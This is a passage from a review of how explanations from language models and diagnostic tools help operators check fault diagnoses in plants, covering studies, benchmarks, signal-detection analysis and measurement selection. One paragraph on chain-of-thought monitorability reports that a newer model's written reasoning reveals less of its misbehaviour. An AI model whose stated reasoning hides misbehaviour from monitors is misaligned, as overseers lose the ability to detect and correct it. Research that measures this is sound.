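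That comparison favours the detectors, because Klymenko had developed them on the same kind of simulated data. The models were also small and fairly old, and a larger one might do better. But the problem with the 26 incidents does not depend on model size, because any model required to justify the verdict will produce a justification even when the verdict is wrong.

### A model that weighs a tool's answer

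A language model that sees both the evidence and a tool's diagnosis can in principle catch the tool's mistakes. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim tests this mainly on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s to compare diagnostic methods. The test uses seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 150 runs of the plant, 25 normal and 25 for each of five faults. The tool is a simple statistical classifier trained on 300 other runs.

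Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so a model that changes its diagnosis after seeing the tool's answer might have changed it anyway. Kim therefore put each case to each model three times. The first prompt contained only the evidence, the next was an exact repeat, and the last added one sentence with the tool's diagnosis. The repeat shows how often answers change for no reason. To measure the harm done by wrong advice, Kim takes the cases a model first got right and calculates

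H = P(wrong after advice) − P(wrong on the repeat)

For example, if 20 per cent of those answers became wrong after advice and 5 per cent became wrong on the repeat, the advice would account for 15 percentage points.

On average, the models were right in 64.67 per cent of cases without the tool and 77.43 per cent with it. The tool alone was right in 83.33 per cent, so a plant that already had the tool would have lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by adding a language model (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 12.0).

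Kim's counts for the seven models together show where the errors came from.

| Who was right beforehand | Cases | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both model and tool | 580 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 295 | 140 |
| Only the model | 99 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 237 |

The models made 237 errors, whereas passing on the tool's answer every time would have produced 175. Always choosing the correct source when model and tool disagreed would have left 76, an accuracy of 92.76 per cent. When their own diagnosis was right, the models caught most of the tool's mistakes, and they replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one only 15 times. But in 140 cases they kept a wrong diagnosis that they could have corrected.

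The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of the 58 corrections the tool offered, but kept only 3 of the 12 correct answers that the tool contradicted. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers but accepted none of the 15 corrections. Neither model was good at judging, case by case, whether to trust the tool or its own answer.

Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. When Kim told the models to judge which diagnosis the evidence supported and not to defer automatically to either source, harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis, harmful acceptances fell to zero, but missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy dropped to 72.2 per cent.

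The prompt pointed out that the tool's diagnosis was not itself physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it too much. The gap could also differ with another tool, because Kim chose one that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative. A higher reasoning setting did not clearly close the gap. In four of the models, it improved accuracy by 5.2 points without the tool and by 2.2 points with it.

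The models in this study returned only a label, without reasons. In a real plant, a model would normally explain its final answer. In each of the 140 missed corrections, it would have given reasons for a wrong diagnosis after the tool had supplied the right one. An operator who saw only the explanation would not know that the tool had given a different answer, so it would be safer to show the tool's answer beside the explanation.

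Better evidence helped the models resist bad advice, at least for bearings. Kim gave them two descriptions of the same Case Western recordings. One was a general summary of the vibration. The other added the frequency that each type of damage should produce and the peaks near those frequencies in the envelope spectrum. In one case, the predicted outer-race frequency was 107.3 Hz, and the nearest peak was at 108.4 Hz and about 24 times as strong as the background. With the fuller description, wrong advice overturned fewer correct diagnoses in six of the seven models, and the average reduction was about 25 percentage points. A technician would want the same peak and predicted frequency, so a system that calculates them for the model should also print them in the explanation.

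When Kim grouped the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem without adding new physical information, the models were no better at resisting wrong advice.

### A model that makes the diagnosis itself

*DiagnosticIQ* tests how well language models choose answers without a specialist tool. Its 6,690 multiple-choice questions come from 118 alarm rules for pumps, chillers, air handling units and other building equipment. Each question describes the machine and the conditions that set off the alarm, and usually asks for the most likely cause or the most relevant repair. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 73.6 per cent across equipment types. Nine practitioners who answered a sample of the questions averaged 45.0 per cent.

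The researchers also asked five experts to rate 27 explanations written by another model, Mistral Large. The experts scored each from 0 to 10, considering whether it cited the right principles and whether a technician would reason that way. Most scores were favourable, but the experts did not agree closely. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.22 to 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

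One of the low-rated explanations sounded sensible but misinterpreted the pump's behavior. The pump's motor drive was running at exactly its average output for the day, while the pressure was more than 4 psi from its target. According to the explanation, the steady output meant that the pump was working normally and the pressure sensors needed attention. An expert rated it 2 out of 10. The rule is meant to detect a drive that isn't changing speed when it should, perhaps because somebody left it in manual mode, so the steady output was a symptom of the fault.

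In a further test, the researchers reversed every comparison in the alarm conditions, so that "above 80 °F" became "below 80 °F", and added "None of the above" to the answers. The original answer no longer followed from the rule, so the new option was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63 per cent of the time and "None of the above" only 21 per cent. None of the eight models tested chose the correct option more than 24 per cent of the time.

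The test may be somewhat too strict. A sensor that needs calibration can read too low as easily as too high, so a few of the original answers might still make sense after the reversal. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand, but they may not have removed every such case.

The experts' ratings and the reversal test also involved different models, so *DiagnosticIQ* does not show that any one model wrote excellent reasons that did not affect its diagnoses. It does show why good ratings are not enough. An explanation may cite a high temperature as the reason for a diagnosis, but if the model gives the same diagnosis when the temperature is low, the temperature did not determine it. An expert cannot detect this by reading only the original explanation, but a developer can do so by reversing the condition and running the model again.

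### Recording the evidence against a diagnosis

A short prose explanation tends to present the evidence for one fault. Several systems give the model a more structured task, but they differ in how much they allow for evidence that does not fit the diagnosis.

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) explains faults in the Tennessee Eastman plant. It detects a fault with principal component analysis, using a statistic called T², which measures how far the plant has moved along its normal patterns of variation. It then picks the sensors that contribute most to T² and passes them to a language model with a detailed description of the plant. The model writes a report on the main changes in the readings, the deduced root cause and how its effects spread through the process. All of this supports the chosen cause, so an operator who wants to know what counts against it has to think of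 a question and ask it in a chat window.

Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, both since superseded, on the simulation's 15 faults with known causes. They ran the test with and without a list of past root causes, omitting the list to imitate a fault that nobody had seen before. They describe the explanations as plausible and actionable, but report occasional hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the data, and a dependence on the sensors that the statistical step selected. If a contribution plot wrongly implicates a healthy sensor, the language model will start its explanation from that sensor.

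*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) asks the model for evidence both for and against each fault it proposes. The model diagnoses faults in a simulated reactor and distillation column, using the monitoring statistics, the sensors that contributed most, the active alarms, the state of the pumps and recent trends. It ranks faults from a fixed catalogue and must also give checks an operator could make to tell the candidates apart.

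Those checks could be very useful. In this plant, a restricted gas vent and a biased pressure sensor look alike at first, and such pairs caused most of the wrong rankings. A second pressure gauge would distinguish them, because its reading would differ from the plant sensor's only if the sensor were biased. An explanation that named this check would help an operator more than a longer argument for either fault.

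However, Vyas and Mercangöz tested only how faults were ranked, not whether the evidence listed with each one was correct or complete. Over 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18, compared with 14 for a simple program that matched symptoms to the catalogue. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time. Half of the scenarios contained more than one fault, and finding any of them counted as a success. These results suggest that an operator should see at least the top three candidates.

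*OperAItor* also describes two ways to check what a language model writes. The model proposed actions, such as starting a standby pump, and justified them. In one version, a second call to the same model reviewed the proposal. In another, a program checked that the action was permitted and that the justification cited evidence from a trusted record of measurements, alarms and equipment states. The program did not count the model's own earlier diagnosis as evidence.

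With no intervention, the simulated plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios. In one set of tests, GPT-5 nano reduced this to 9 with no review, 11 with review by a second model call, and 5 with the check against the record. In a later set, the smallest model, Llama 3.2, had 13, 15 and 7 shutdowns under the same three conditions. Each scenario ran only once per version, and other parts of the system may also have differed, so small differences are weak evidence. In these cases, checking the model's reasons against measurements apparently reduced shutdowns, but asking the same model whether its reasons were good did not.

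Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, keep the most detailed record of the three. Their system diagnoses failures in data centres. It breaks each hypothesis into claims that the data could confirm or refute, and language-model agents with different specialities look for evidence. An agent marks each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle with the evidence available. The system then ranks each hypothesis h by

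Score(h) = number of "supports" − number of "contradicts"

with the sum running over all the claims under that hypothesis.

Bi and colleagues warn that this score is not a probability, and reading it as one can mislead. A hypothesis with four supported claims and one contradicted claim scores 3, and outranks a rival with two supported claims and no contradictions. But a single contradiction can be enough to reject a hypothesis, just as one active residual was enough for PRO-AID to rule out a thermocouple as the sole cause. The system partly guards against this by not declaring a case resolved while an important conflict remains. Instead, it can mark the diagnosis as provisional, request more evidence, or report that it is stuck.

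In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and signs of storage trouble. A version of the system without the detailed record concluded that the disks were overloaded. The full system left the diagnosis open but favoured an overloaded application. It kept two alternatives, listed conflicts between the findings and the hypotheses, and recommended a check that could distinguish between the leading explanations.

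Bi and colleagues compared the two versions on 66 real incidents, using GPT-5.4 to mark the results against engineers' accounts. The detailed record raised the average mark for the diagnosis from 51.0 to 57.7, and the mark for the reasoning behind it from 44.0 to 50.5. However, the system reached a conclusion in only 62 cases with the record, down from 65. The reasoning mark is partly based on displaying evidence, alternatives and contradictions, which favours a system designed to display them. The comparison involved no operators and covered computer failures rather than machine faults, so it is not known whether the record would help in a plant.

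In a smaller test on ten incidents, the researchers removed the links between findings and evidence, so an engineer could no longer trace the conclusions back to the data. The mark for reasoning fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the mark for the final diagnosis fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. A reader would therefore have had trouble telling from a fluent conclusion alone whether there was evidence behind it.

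### Written reasoning and the reasoning a model used

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This can look like one of MYCIN's traces, but MYCIN printed the rules it had applied, whereas a language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to match how it reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes readable and complete reasoning from faithful reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold before anyone can use this text to monitor a model. Newer models may also reveal less. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. This research concerns misbehaviour rather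 than machine faults, but it gives no reason to assume that the reasons a model writes beside a diagnosis are the ones that produced it.

An operator should read the reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis as claims about the machine. "The vibration repeats once per turn of the shaft" is useful if a technician can confirm it by measuring, whether or not the model relied on it. "I considered resonance and ruled it out" is not evidence that the pump is free of resonance, so the technician still needs the result of a bump test.

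## What an operator needs in order to check a diagnosis

The operator usually has to check whether the system's claims about the machine are true. In the expert systems that Woods (1985) examined in *Cognitive Technologies*, the program asked the user for data and produced an answer that was usually right. The user could ask for a justification, then had to accept the answer or override it. Woods concluded that this design uses the person as a filter for the program's mistakes.

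An operator who only filters the machine's diagnoses is responsible for the outcome but has little real authority. Woods called this a double bind and expected some people to escape it by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable and rejecting everything, and others by accepting everything because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. An operator who consults a program remains responsible for the problem, whereas someone who refers it to a human specialist generally hands over the responsibility too.

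Filtering also takes skill, which people may lose if a program does the diagnosing. Woods quotes an account of circuit-design software that left five wires unconnected. The engineer did not know why the program had placed the other parts as it did, so had to rethink the whole problem to finish the job. Some vendors also had commercial reasons to explain little. Woods had heard developers worry that printed rules would help competitors build similar systems, and reported fears that an employee who learned diagnosis from good explanations might leave and compete with the firm.

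Southwick proposed that an explanation helps with this job if the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. Some explanations satisfy people without giving them what they would need to reject the answer. "Bearing 2 is damaged, so replace it at the next stop" is easy to act on, but it gives a technician no way to discover that the damage is actually in bearing 1.

### Sensitivity and criterion

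When Woods wrote, very little was known about how well people tell correct machine answers from wrong ones. Woods suggested in a footnote measuring this with signal detection theory, which separates *sensitivity* (how well a person distinguishes right diagnoses from wrong ones) from the *criterion* (how much evidence the person demands before accepting a diagnosis). A simple count of accepted diagnoses combines the two.

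Let H be the share of right diagnoses that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. An operator who accepts right and wrong diagnoses equally often has a sensitivity of zero. A negative criterion means a leaning towards acceptance.

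In an invented example, a system makes 100 diagnoses, and 80 are right. Operators judge them with no explanation, with a persuasive explanation, and with a checkable explanation.

| Explanation | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Persuasive | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 | 0.68 | −1.62 |
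| Checkable | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92 | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The persuasive explanation leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged, because operators accept six more right diagnoses and six more wrong ones. Its main effect is on the criterion, meaning how readily operators accept a diagnosis. Operators who accepted all 100 diagnoses unread would also make 80 correct decisions, so in the first two rows their review adds nothing to the machine's accuracy. Only the checkable explanation makes operators much better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. With so few wrong diagnoses, a real experiment could not distinguish the difference between sensitivities of 0.68 and 1.03 from chance variation, but it could detect the rise to 2.49.

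Real data can show the same shift. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), members of the public checked answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from wildlife articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People who saw an explanation by the same model, presented as the work of a different AI, accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers, while people who saw three relevant passages from the article accepted 64.7 per cent. Combined with each group's overall accuracy, these figures imply that the explanation group accepted about 98 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, while the passage group accepted about 84 per cent of right answers and 19 per cent of wrong ones. Sensitivity was therefore similar in the two groups, between 1.8 and 1.9.

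So the explanations made people more accepting without making them noticeably better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The passages did not raise sensitivity either. Readers with the whole article had a sensitivity of about 2.0, but took 46 seconds per answer, compared with 33 with passages and 25 with explanations. These sensitivities are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that putting evidence beside an answer is not enough to make the answer checkable.

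*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten sets of decisions, including skin-cancer diagnosis and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong, was only about 0.4, and they leaned strongly towards rejecting the advice. Across 16 conditions in which the AI also explained its answers, this ability showed no clear overall improvement.

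### How much acceptance is right

Sensitivity tells only half the story, because the best criterion depends on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for it. In terms of diagnoses, the operator should reject one only when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right, where

β = (chance it is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right one ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

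Under the invented costs for fouling at the Salem pumps, dismissing a correct warning wastes 900 and acting on a false one wastes 90, a ratio of 10. If 80 per cent of warnings are right, the odds are 4 to 1 and β is 4 × 10 = 40, so the operator should need very strong evidence before dismissing a warning. For an all-clear, the corresponding mistakes waste 490 and 500, and β is about 4.

The three groups of operators would waste the following amounts if all 100 diagnoses were warnings of fouling, or if all 100 were all-clears.

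| Explanation | Waste on 100 warnings | Waste on 100 all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,280 | 9,920 |
| Persuasive | 3,420 | 9,980 |
| Checkable | 3,960 | 3,960 |
| Operator accepts everything | 1,800 | 10,000 |

On warnings, operators waste less with the persuasive explanation than with the checkable one, and least by accepting every warning. Operators with checkable explanations still dismiss four correct warnings, at a cost of 900 each. If they kept their sensitivity but applied the right threshold, their waste would fall to about 1,300 (assuming the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width). On all-clears, only the checkable explanation helps, and it saves a great deal. Operators therefore need a way to check a diagnosis and guidance on how strong the contrary evidence must be to reject that particular diagnosis.

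Accepting a wrong diagnosis is therefore sometimes the right decision. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading reliance. Grading by outcome counts every accepted error as overreliance. When reliance is graded by strategy, it is appropriate if the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. Fok and Weld prefer grading by strategy because two identical cases can turn out differently. The first table uses outcome grading, which suits a comparison of explanations but would be unfair for judging an individual operator.

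### What makes an explanation checkable

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which concerns software that writes programs, distinguishes an explanation of why an output might be right from an interface that gives a reviewer a practical way to discover that it is wrong. An operator checking a fault diagnosis needs the second. The explanation must therefore meet four requirements, each of which is harder to meet in a plant than it sounds. It must provide evidence that a person can inspect independently, include a prediction that would fail if the diagnosis were wrong, list the alternative diagnoses, and take less work to check than diagnosing the fault afresh.

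Evidence is independent only with respect to a particular error, so the explanation should identify where each reading comes from. Suppose a system blames a blocked strainer for low pressure at a pump, and the operator reads the same low pressure on a local gauge. If the gauge and the electronic transmitter share one narrow tube from the pipe, debris in the tube will make both wrong together. The gauge can therefore check the transmitter and the data path, but not the tube. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, adds that the person must be able to notice the relevant cue, and that a poor display or too little time can prevent this.

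The river-water pump shows why operators need a check that could prove the diagnosis wrong. A damaged impeller causes heavy shaft movement once per turn, but so does a bent shaft. Measuring the movement again would therefore seem to confirm the impeller diagnosis even if the real fault were a bent shaft. A better check is to turn the shaft slowly by hand with a dial gauge against it. A bent shaft wobbles at any speed, whereas an unbalanced impeller pulls a straight shaft sideways only when it spins fast. Even this test could have misled the plant, because the pump turned out to have both a bent shaft and bent blade tips. A wobble would have revealed the bent shaft without ruling out the blade damage.

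Most checks are not conclusive. Suppose 90 per cent of right diagnoses pass a check and 30 per cent of wrong ones do. A diagnosis that starts with an 80 per cent chance of being right rises to 92 per cent if it passes and falls to 36 per cent if it fails. A technician who rejected every such diagnosis that failed would be rejecting a right one more than a third of the time. Some checks provide stronger evidence when they pass than when they fail. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze, where a valid route proves that there is a way out, but an invalid route does not prove that there is none. Similarly, a clear peak at a bearing's fault frequency is good evidence of damage, but a missing peak is weaker evidence of health, since some real faults produce no clear peak.

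### Naming the alternatives

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one fault over a named alternative. It leaves out evidence that both faults would produce and keeps the evidence on which they differ, so each alternative needs its own evidence. The shaft's 16 mils of movement doesn't support the impeller over a bent shaft, because either fault would produce it. The slow turn by hand could decide between those two. The bump test supports the impeller over resonance.

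Fok and Weld illustrate this with the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. Showing only the route to the recommended exit does little to help a person check the answer, because they can't compare it with the other routes. Fok and Weld predict, but did not test, that showing the shortest route to each exit would let people verify the answer. Some designs apply the same idea by presenting evidence for and against several options without recommending any of them. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a milder version for fact-checking, in which the interface gives a verdict and a level of certainty, marks the parts of the evidence that raised or lowered the certainty, and lets the reader open the source.

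The reader must also be able to see which possible fault each piece of evidence concerns. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with five language models that checked restaurant recommendations. As the accompanying account of the work grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent. All the models caught nearly every error throughout, so the added detail had made them stricter. When the restaurant reviews did not show which restaurant they described, the models gave that as the reason for about 60 per cent of their false rejections. Labelling the reviews greatly reduced the false rejections but did not eliminate them. Human operators may behave differently, but a list of abnormal readings that doesn't show which fault each one supports would probably cause them similar trouble.

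Alternative diagnoses matter even more once the operator has rejected one, because the machine is still broken. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether a system is right. The system is right 10 per cent of the time, and the two people working alone are right 80 and 50 per cent of the time. With the system's help they reach only 82 and 55 per cent, because checking does not give them the answer in the other 90 per cent of cases. A ranked list of other possible faults, each with its evidence, would give a technician something to check next.

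The hardest case for a contrastive explanation is a true fault that is missing from the system's list of faults. The pump rules in the earlier example had no entry for a bent shaft, so the program could only have compared the impeller with the other causes in its rules. Comparison with a weak alternative can make a wrong diagnosis look stronger. A system can limit this problem by letting the technician name an alternative and by reporting any reading that none of its listed faults explains.

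### When checking costs as much as diagnosing

A check is pointless if it takes more effort than it saves. To inspect the impeller directly, the plant had to send divers down or lift the pump out, and lifting it out is a large part of the repair. An explanation that offered only this check would hardly help the managers. Fok and Weld suggest that partial help, such as a maze route that is 90 per cent complete, may be enough. For the pump, partial help might be a comparison with last year's bump test and a quick measurement of shaft movement, with divers sent down only if needed.

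Technicians can also diagnose the fault themselves and compare answers. Woods saw this as a plausible way to filter a machine's output, but noted that the person then duplicates the machine's work when a different contribution might be more valuable. Berger and colleagues argue for duplication. In their procedure, a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer, and a second person decides when they disagree. They reconstructed the procedure's results from existing judgments in the ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

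That procedure involves no explanations, so it is a useful baseline for judging them. It works poorly, though, when people have little skill at the task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time, some forms of explained advice did better. An experienced vibration analyst could reasonably diagnose the pump before looking at the system's answer, but a new operator on a night shift probably could not.

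### Choosing the next measurement

When the evidence leaves several diagnoses standing, the most useful thing an explanation can offer is the measurement that would best separate them. De Kleer and Williams (1987) choose it by calculating how much each possible measurement would be expected to reduce the uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of diagnosis i. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and two equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit. The expected information gain from a measurement is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

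gain = E(now) − Σ P(result) × E(after that result)

In the circuit of multipliers and adders, four diagnoses remained: A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2. If each part has a failure probability of 0.01, as before, and we consider only these four diagnoses, A1 and M1 each have a probability of 49.5 per cent, and each pair has 0.5 per cent. The entropy is 1.08 bits. The next table gives the value each diagnosis predicts at the three unmeasured points.

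| Measurement | If A1 is faulty | If M1 is faulty | If M2 and M3 are faulty | If M2 and A2 are faulty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of M1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 bit |
| Output of M2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.08 bits |
| Output of M3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.05 bits |

The output of M1 distinguishes between the two leading diagnoses. A reading of 4 leaves only the diagnosis that M1 is broken. A reading of 6 rules out that diagnosis and raises the probability that A1 is broken to 98 per cent. Any other value would mean that none of the four diagnoses is correct and at least two parts are broken.

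A technician would learn almost nothing from measuring the output of M2, even though an explanation that recommended this check would seem careful. The output is 99 per cent certain to be 6 whichever of the leading diagnoses is right. The circuit already suggests this value, since G is 12 and M3 should supply 6 of it. A technician who suspected A1 might feel reassured by finding the predicted 6, but A1 and M1 would still be equally likely.

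The calculation covers only the next measurement. De Kleer and Williams considered working out whole sequences of measurements but judged that this would take too much computation. *DynamicHS* (2020) notes that proposing the best measurement is an NP-hard problem, which is why practical systems use shortcuts. A simple one, from Roos, is to measure where the chance of finding the predicted healthy value is about one half. For the output of M1 the chance is 50.5 per cent, so this rule picks the same point.

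Tests on real machines are also noisier than tests on digital circuits. If the measurement of M1 gave the wrong one of the two values one time in ten, its expected gain would drop from 1.00 bit to about 0.53. The calculation also ignores differences in cost between tests. Rechecking a stored waveform may be worth doing before a more informative test that needs a shutdown.

A test that provides a lot of information may still not be worth its cost. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value information by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. If a pump has an 80 per cent chance of being fouled, a perfect test would remove 0.72 bits of uncertainty. But at the fouling costs given earlier, the operator should do the maintenance even without a test, so the test helps only when it rules out fouling. That happens one time in five and saves 90,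 for an average saving of 18. If the test costs more than 18, the operator should skip it. The customer who replaced both bearings at a planned stop made a similar choice.

### The argument that only verification helps

Fok and Weld give the fullest argument for putting checkability first. It runs as follows:

1. A person and a system make a decision together, and the aim is for the pair to do better than either would alone.
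2. To achieve this, the person must accept the system's answer in some cases and reject it in others. Always accepting gives the system's accuracy, and always ignoring it gives the person's own.
3. To choose well between accepting and rejecting, the person must be able to tell whether the answer in front of them is right, with less effort than solving the problem from scratch.
4. Most explanations describe how the system weighed its inputs. This seldom settles whether the answer is right, because a system can have a credible reason and still be wrong, or a bad reason and still be right.
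5. Explanations therefore improve decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify.

In support, they list 29 experimental tasks. They judge that the explanations let people verify the system's answers in five, including mazes and factual questions. In all five, the person and system together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the system's answers and confidence scores were enough without any explanation.

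The pattern is striking but weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also involve different tasks from most of the failures, and a maze may suit this kind of teamwork for other reasons. A stronger test would pair the same diagnoses with two kinds of explanation that differ only in how easy they are for people to check.

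The third premise is the most open to challenge. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow can override it there without verifying the setting. Fok and Weld use this example and accept that knowing when a system fails can help a person and the system perform better together than either would alone. Similarly, an operator who knows that a classifier is unreliable during start-up can override it then. A note that the pump is running at a load absent from the training data could improve a decision, even though it doesn't help verify the diagnosis.

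Guo and colleagues make the objection formally. They imagine an ideal reader who has all the data and knows how the data relate to the true state. An explanation computed from the data and the system's answer gives this reader no new information, so its value must lie in helping real people make fuller use of information they already have. They conclude that verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the true state. A message with little information about the fault may be more useful if it makes a technician trust a reading taken by hand.

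Fok and Weld could reply that they treat verification as a matter of degree, and that a message which sends a technician to the decisive reading does make the diagnosis easier to verify. But if anything that helps a person judge an answer counts as verification, their conclusion is close to true by definition. A narrower definition, in which verification means finding out whether this particular answer is right, is more useful to a designer. Under that definition, the conclusion describes a strong tendency with known exceptions, including the snow example.

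An experiment on fake hotel reviews shows why the aim in the first premise matters. Guo and colleagues reanalysed it and found that genuine heat maps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Random highlights cannot help anyone verify an answer, but people alone were near chance on this task and the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, so anything that made people accept its answers more often would have raised their accuracy. Fok and Weld would not count this as a success, because people using the AI still did no better than the AI alone.

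Their standard is demanding for a plant, where rules or insurers may require a person to decide however accurate the system is. They concede that explanations can help a person get closer to the system's accuracy in such settings, and that people may learn over time from faithful explanations what a system can do.

The argument fits fault diagnosis better than it fits many of the tasks in their table. A cracked bearing race already exists, so a technician can look for its effects. When a court makes its decision, nobody can check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet. A forecast that the bearing will last another 40 days is more like that prediction, and no explanation can make it fully checkable on the day it is made.

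### Understanding the algorithm or the process

*Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis*, from a research group at the Dresden University of Technology, compares both kinds of help. In one project, a neural network inspects pictures of chocolate bars, and a saliency map is meant to help people understand the algorithm by highlighting the areas the network used. In another, diagrams show how the stages of a food-processing and packaging line affect one another, so that operators can understand the production process and why a fault occurred.

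Suppose the network rejects a bar and its map highlights a broken corner. The operator can easily check the verdict by looking at the corner, but the map does not help the operator decide whether the bar broke in the mould or on the conveyor. For that, the operator needs to know what each stage does to a bar and what other signs a fault there would leave, such as the same corner breaking on every bar from one mould.

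If the map highlights the edge of the conveyor instead, the operator has learned that the network is using something irrelevant. This is a good reason to distrust the network, but the bar may still be defective, so the operator has to inspect it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, between what a model computes and whether its output matches the world.

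It is also difficult to decide how much knowledge of the process to show. The Dresden group is comparing simple chains of cause and effect with fuller models. The simple chains are easier to follow but leave out real interactions, which can include the path by which the fault spread. A fuller model may contain that path, but it may also overwhelm the operator, who would have to find the path among many others.

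### What stated confidence adds

A percentage beside a diagnosis is the simplest help a system can give, and it can be effective. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the diagnoses are right, so that those given 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that, of the 100 diagnoses in the invented example, 60 have a confidence of 95 per cent and 40 have about 58 per cent. If the figures are calibrated, 57 of the first group and 23 of the second are right. An operator who checked only the 40 doubtful diagnoses would examine 17 of the 20 errors. An explanation should help operators more than these percentages do before anyone credits it with improving decisions.

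The confidence figure shows which diagnoses to check, but not how to check them. It can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see from the control room. A classifier that has learned to associate high temperature with a fault will report high confidence when a biased thermometer reads high, because the confidence comes from the same bad reading. A system that divides 100 per cent among a fixed list of faults will give most of it to a listed fault even when the true fault is not on the list. Figures calibrated on one pump may not be calibrated for another, or for the same pump after a change of load.

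Woods warned that many systems' likelihood figures only rank the faults. A fault scoring 0.8 is then more likely than one scoring 0.4, but not necessarily twice as likely, although any reader would take it that way. A likelihood is also not enough to decide what to do, since that depends on the costs too, as it did for the Scania trucks.

The meaning of a warning also depends on how readily the system gives one. Suppose an alarm catches 95 per cent of faults but also sounds for 20 per cent of healthy machines. If 2 per cent of machines are faulty, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are genuine. With a stricter setting that caught 80 per cent of faults and sounded for 1 per cent of healthy machines, about 62 per cent would be genuine. Woods reports that an automated monitor's evidence quickly loses value to the person if the monitor is biased towards or against raising alarms, even when it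 is a sensitive detector. An operator can make much better use of "95 per cent confident" if the display also shows how many earlier diagnoses with that figure, on this machine, were right.

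## What maintenance work demands of an explanation

A maintenance job involves not only checking the diagnosis but also finding the component, reaching it with the right tool, deciding whether the repair can wait, and leaving enough of a record for the next shift to continue. Studies of people at work show where this process is held up, and therefore what an explanation needs to provide.

### Where troubleshooting gets stuck

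*Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems* (Bereiter and Miller, 1990) examines how maintenance staff diagnose faults in computer-controlled factories. Even experts had difficulty collecting background information, testing hypotheses, attempting repairs, and forming beliefs about what caused the failure. An attribution shown beside a diagnosis helps mainly with the last of these. A technician working on the power station's river-water pump would need help with all four.

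| Difficulty | What would help with the pump |
|---|---|
| Background information | The date and result of the last bump test, and any recent work on the mounting |
| Testing hypotheses | A test that gives different results for a damaged impeller and a bent shaft |
| Repair attempts | A list of parts that people have replaced or adjusted, and whether the vibration changed afterwards |
| Beliefs about causes | Other faults that would produce the same readings |

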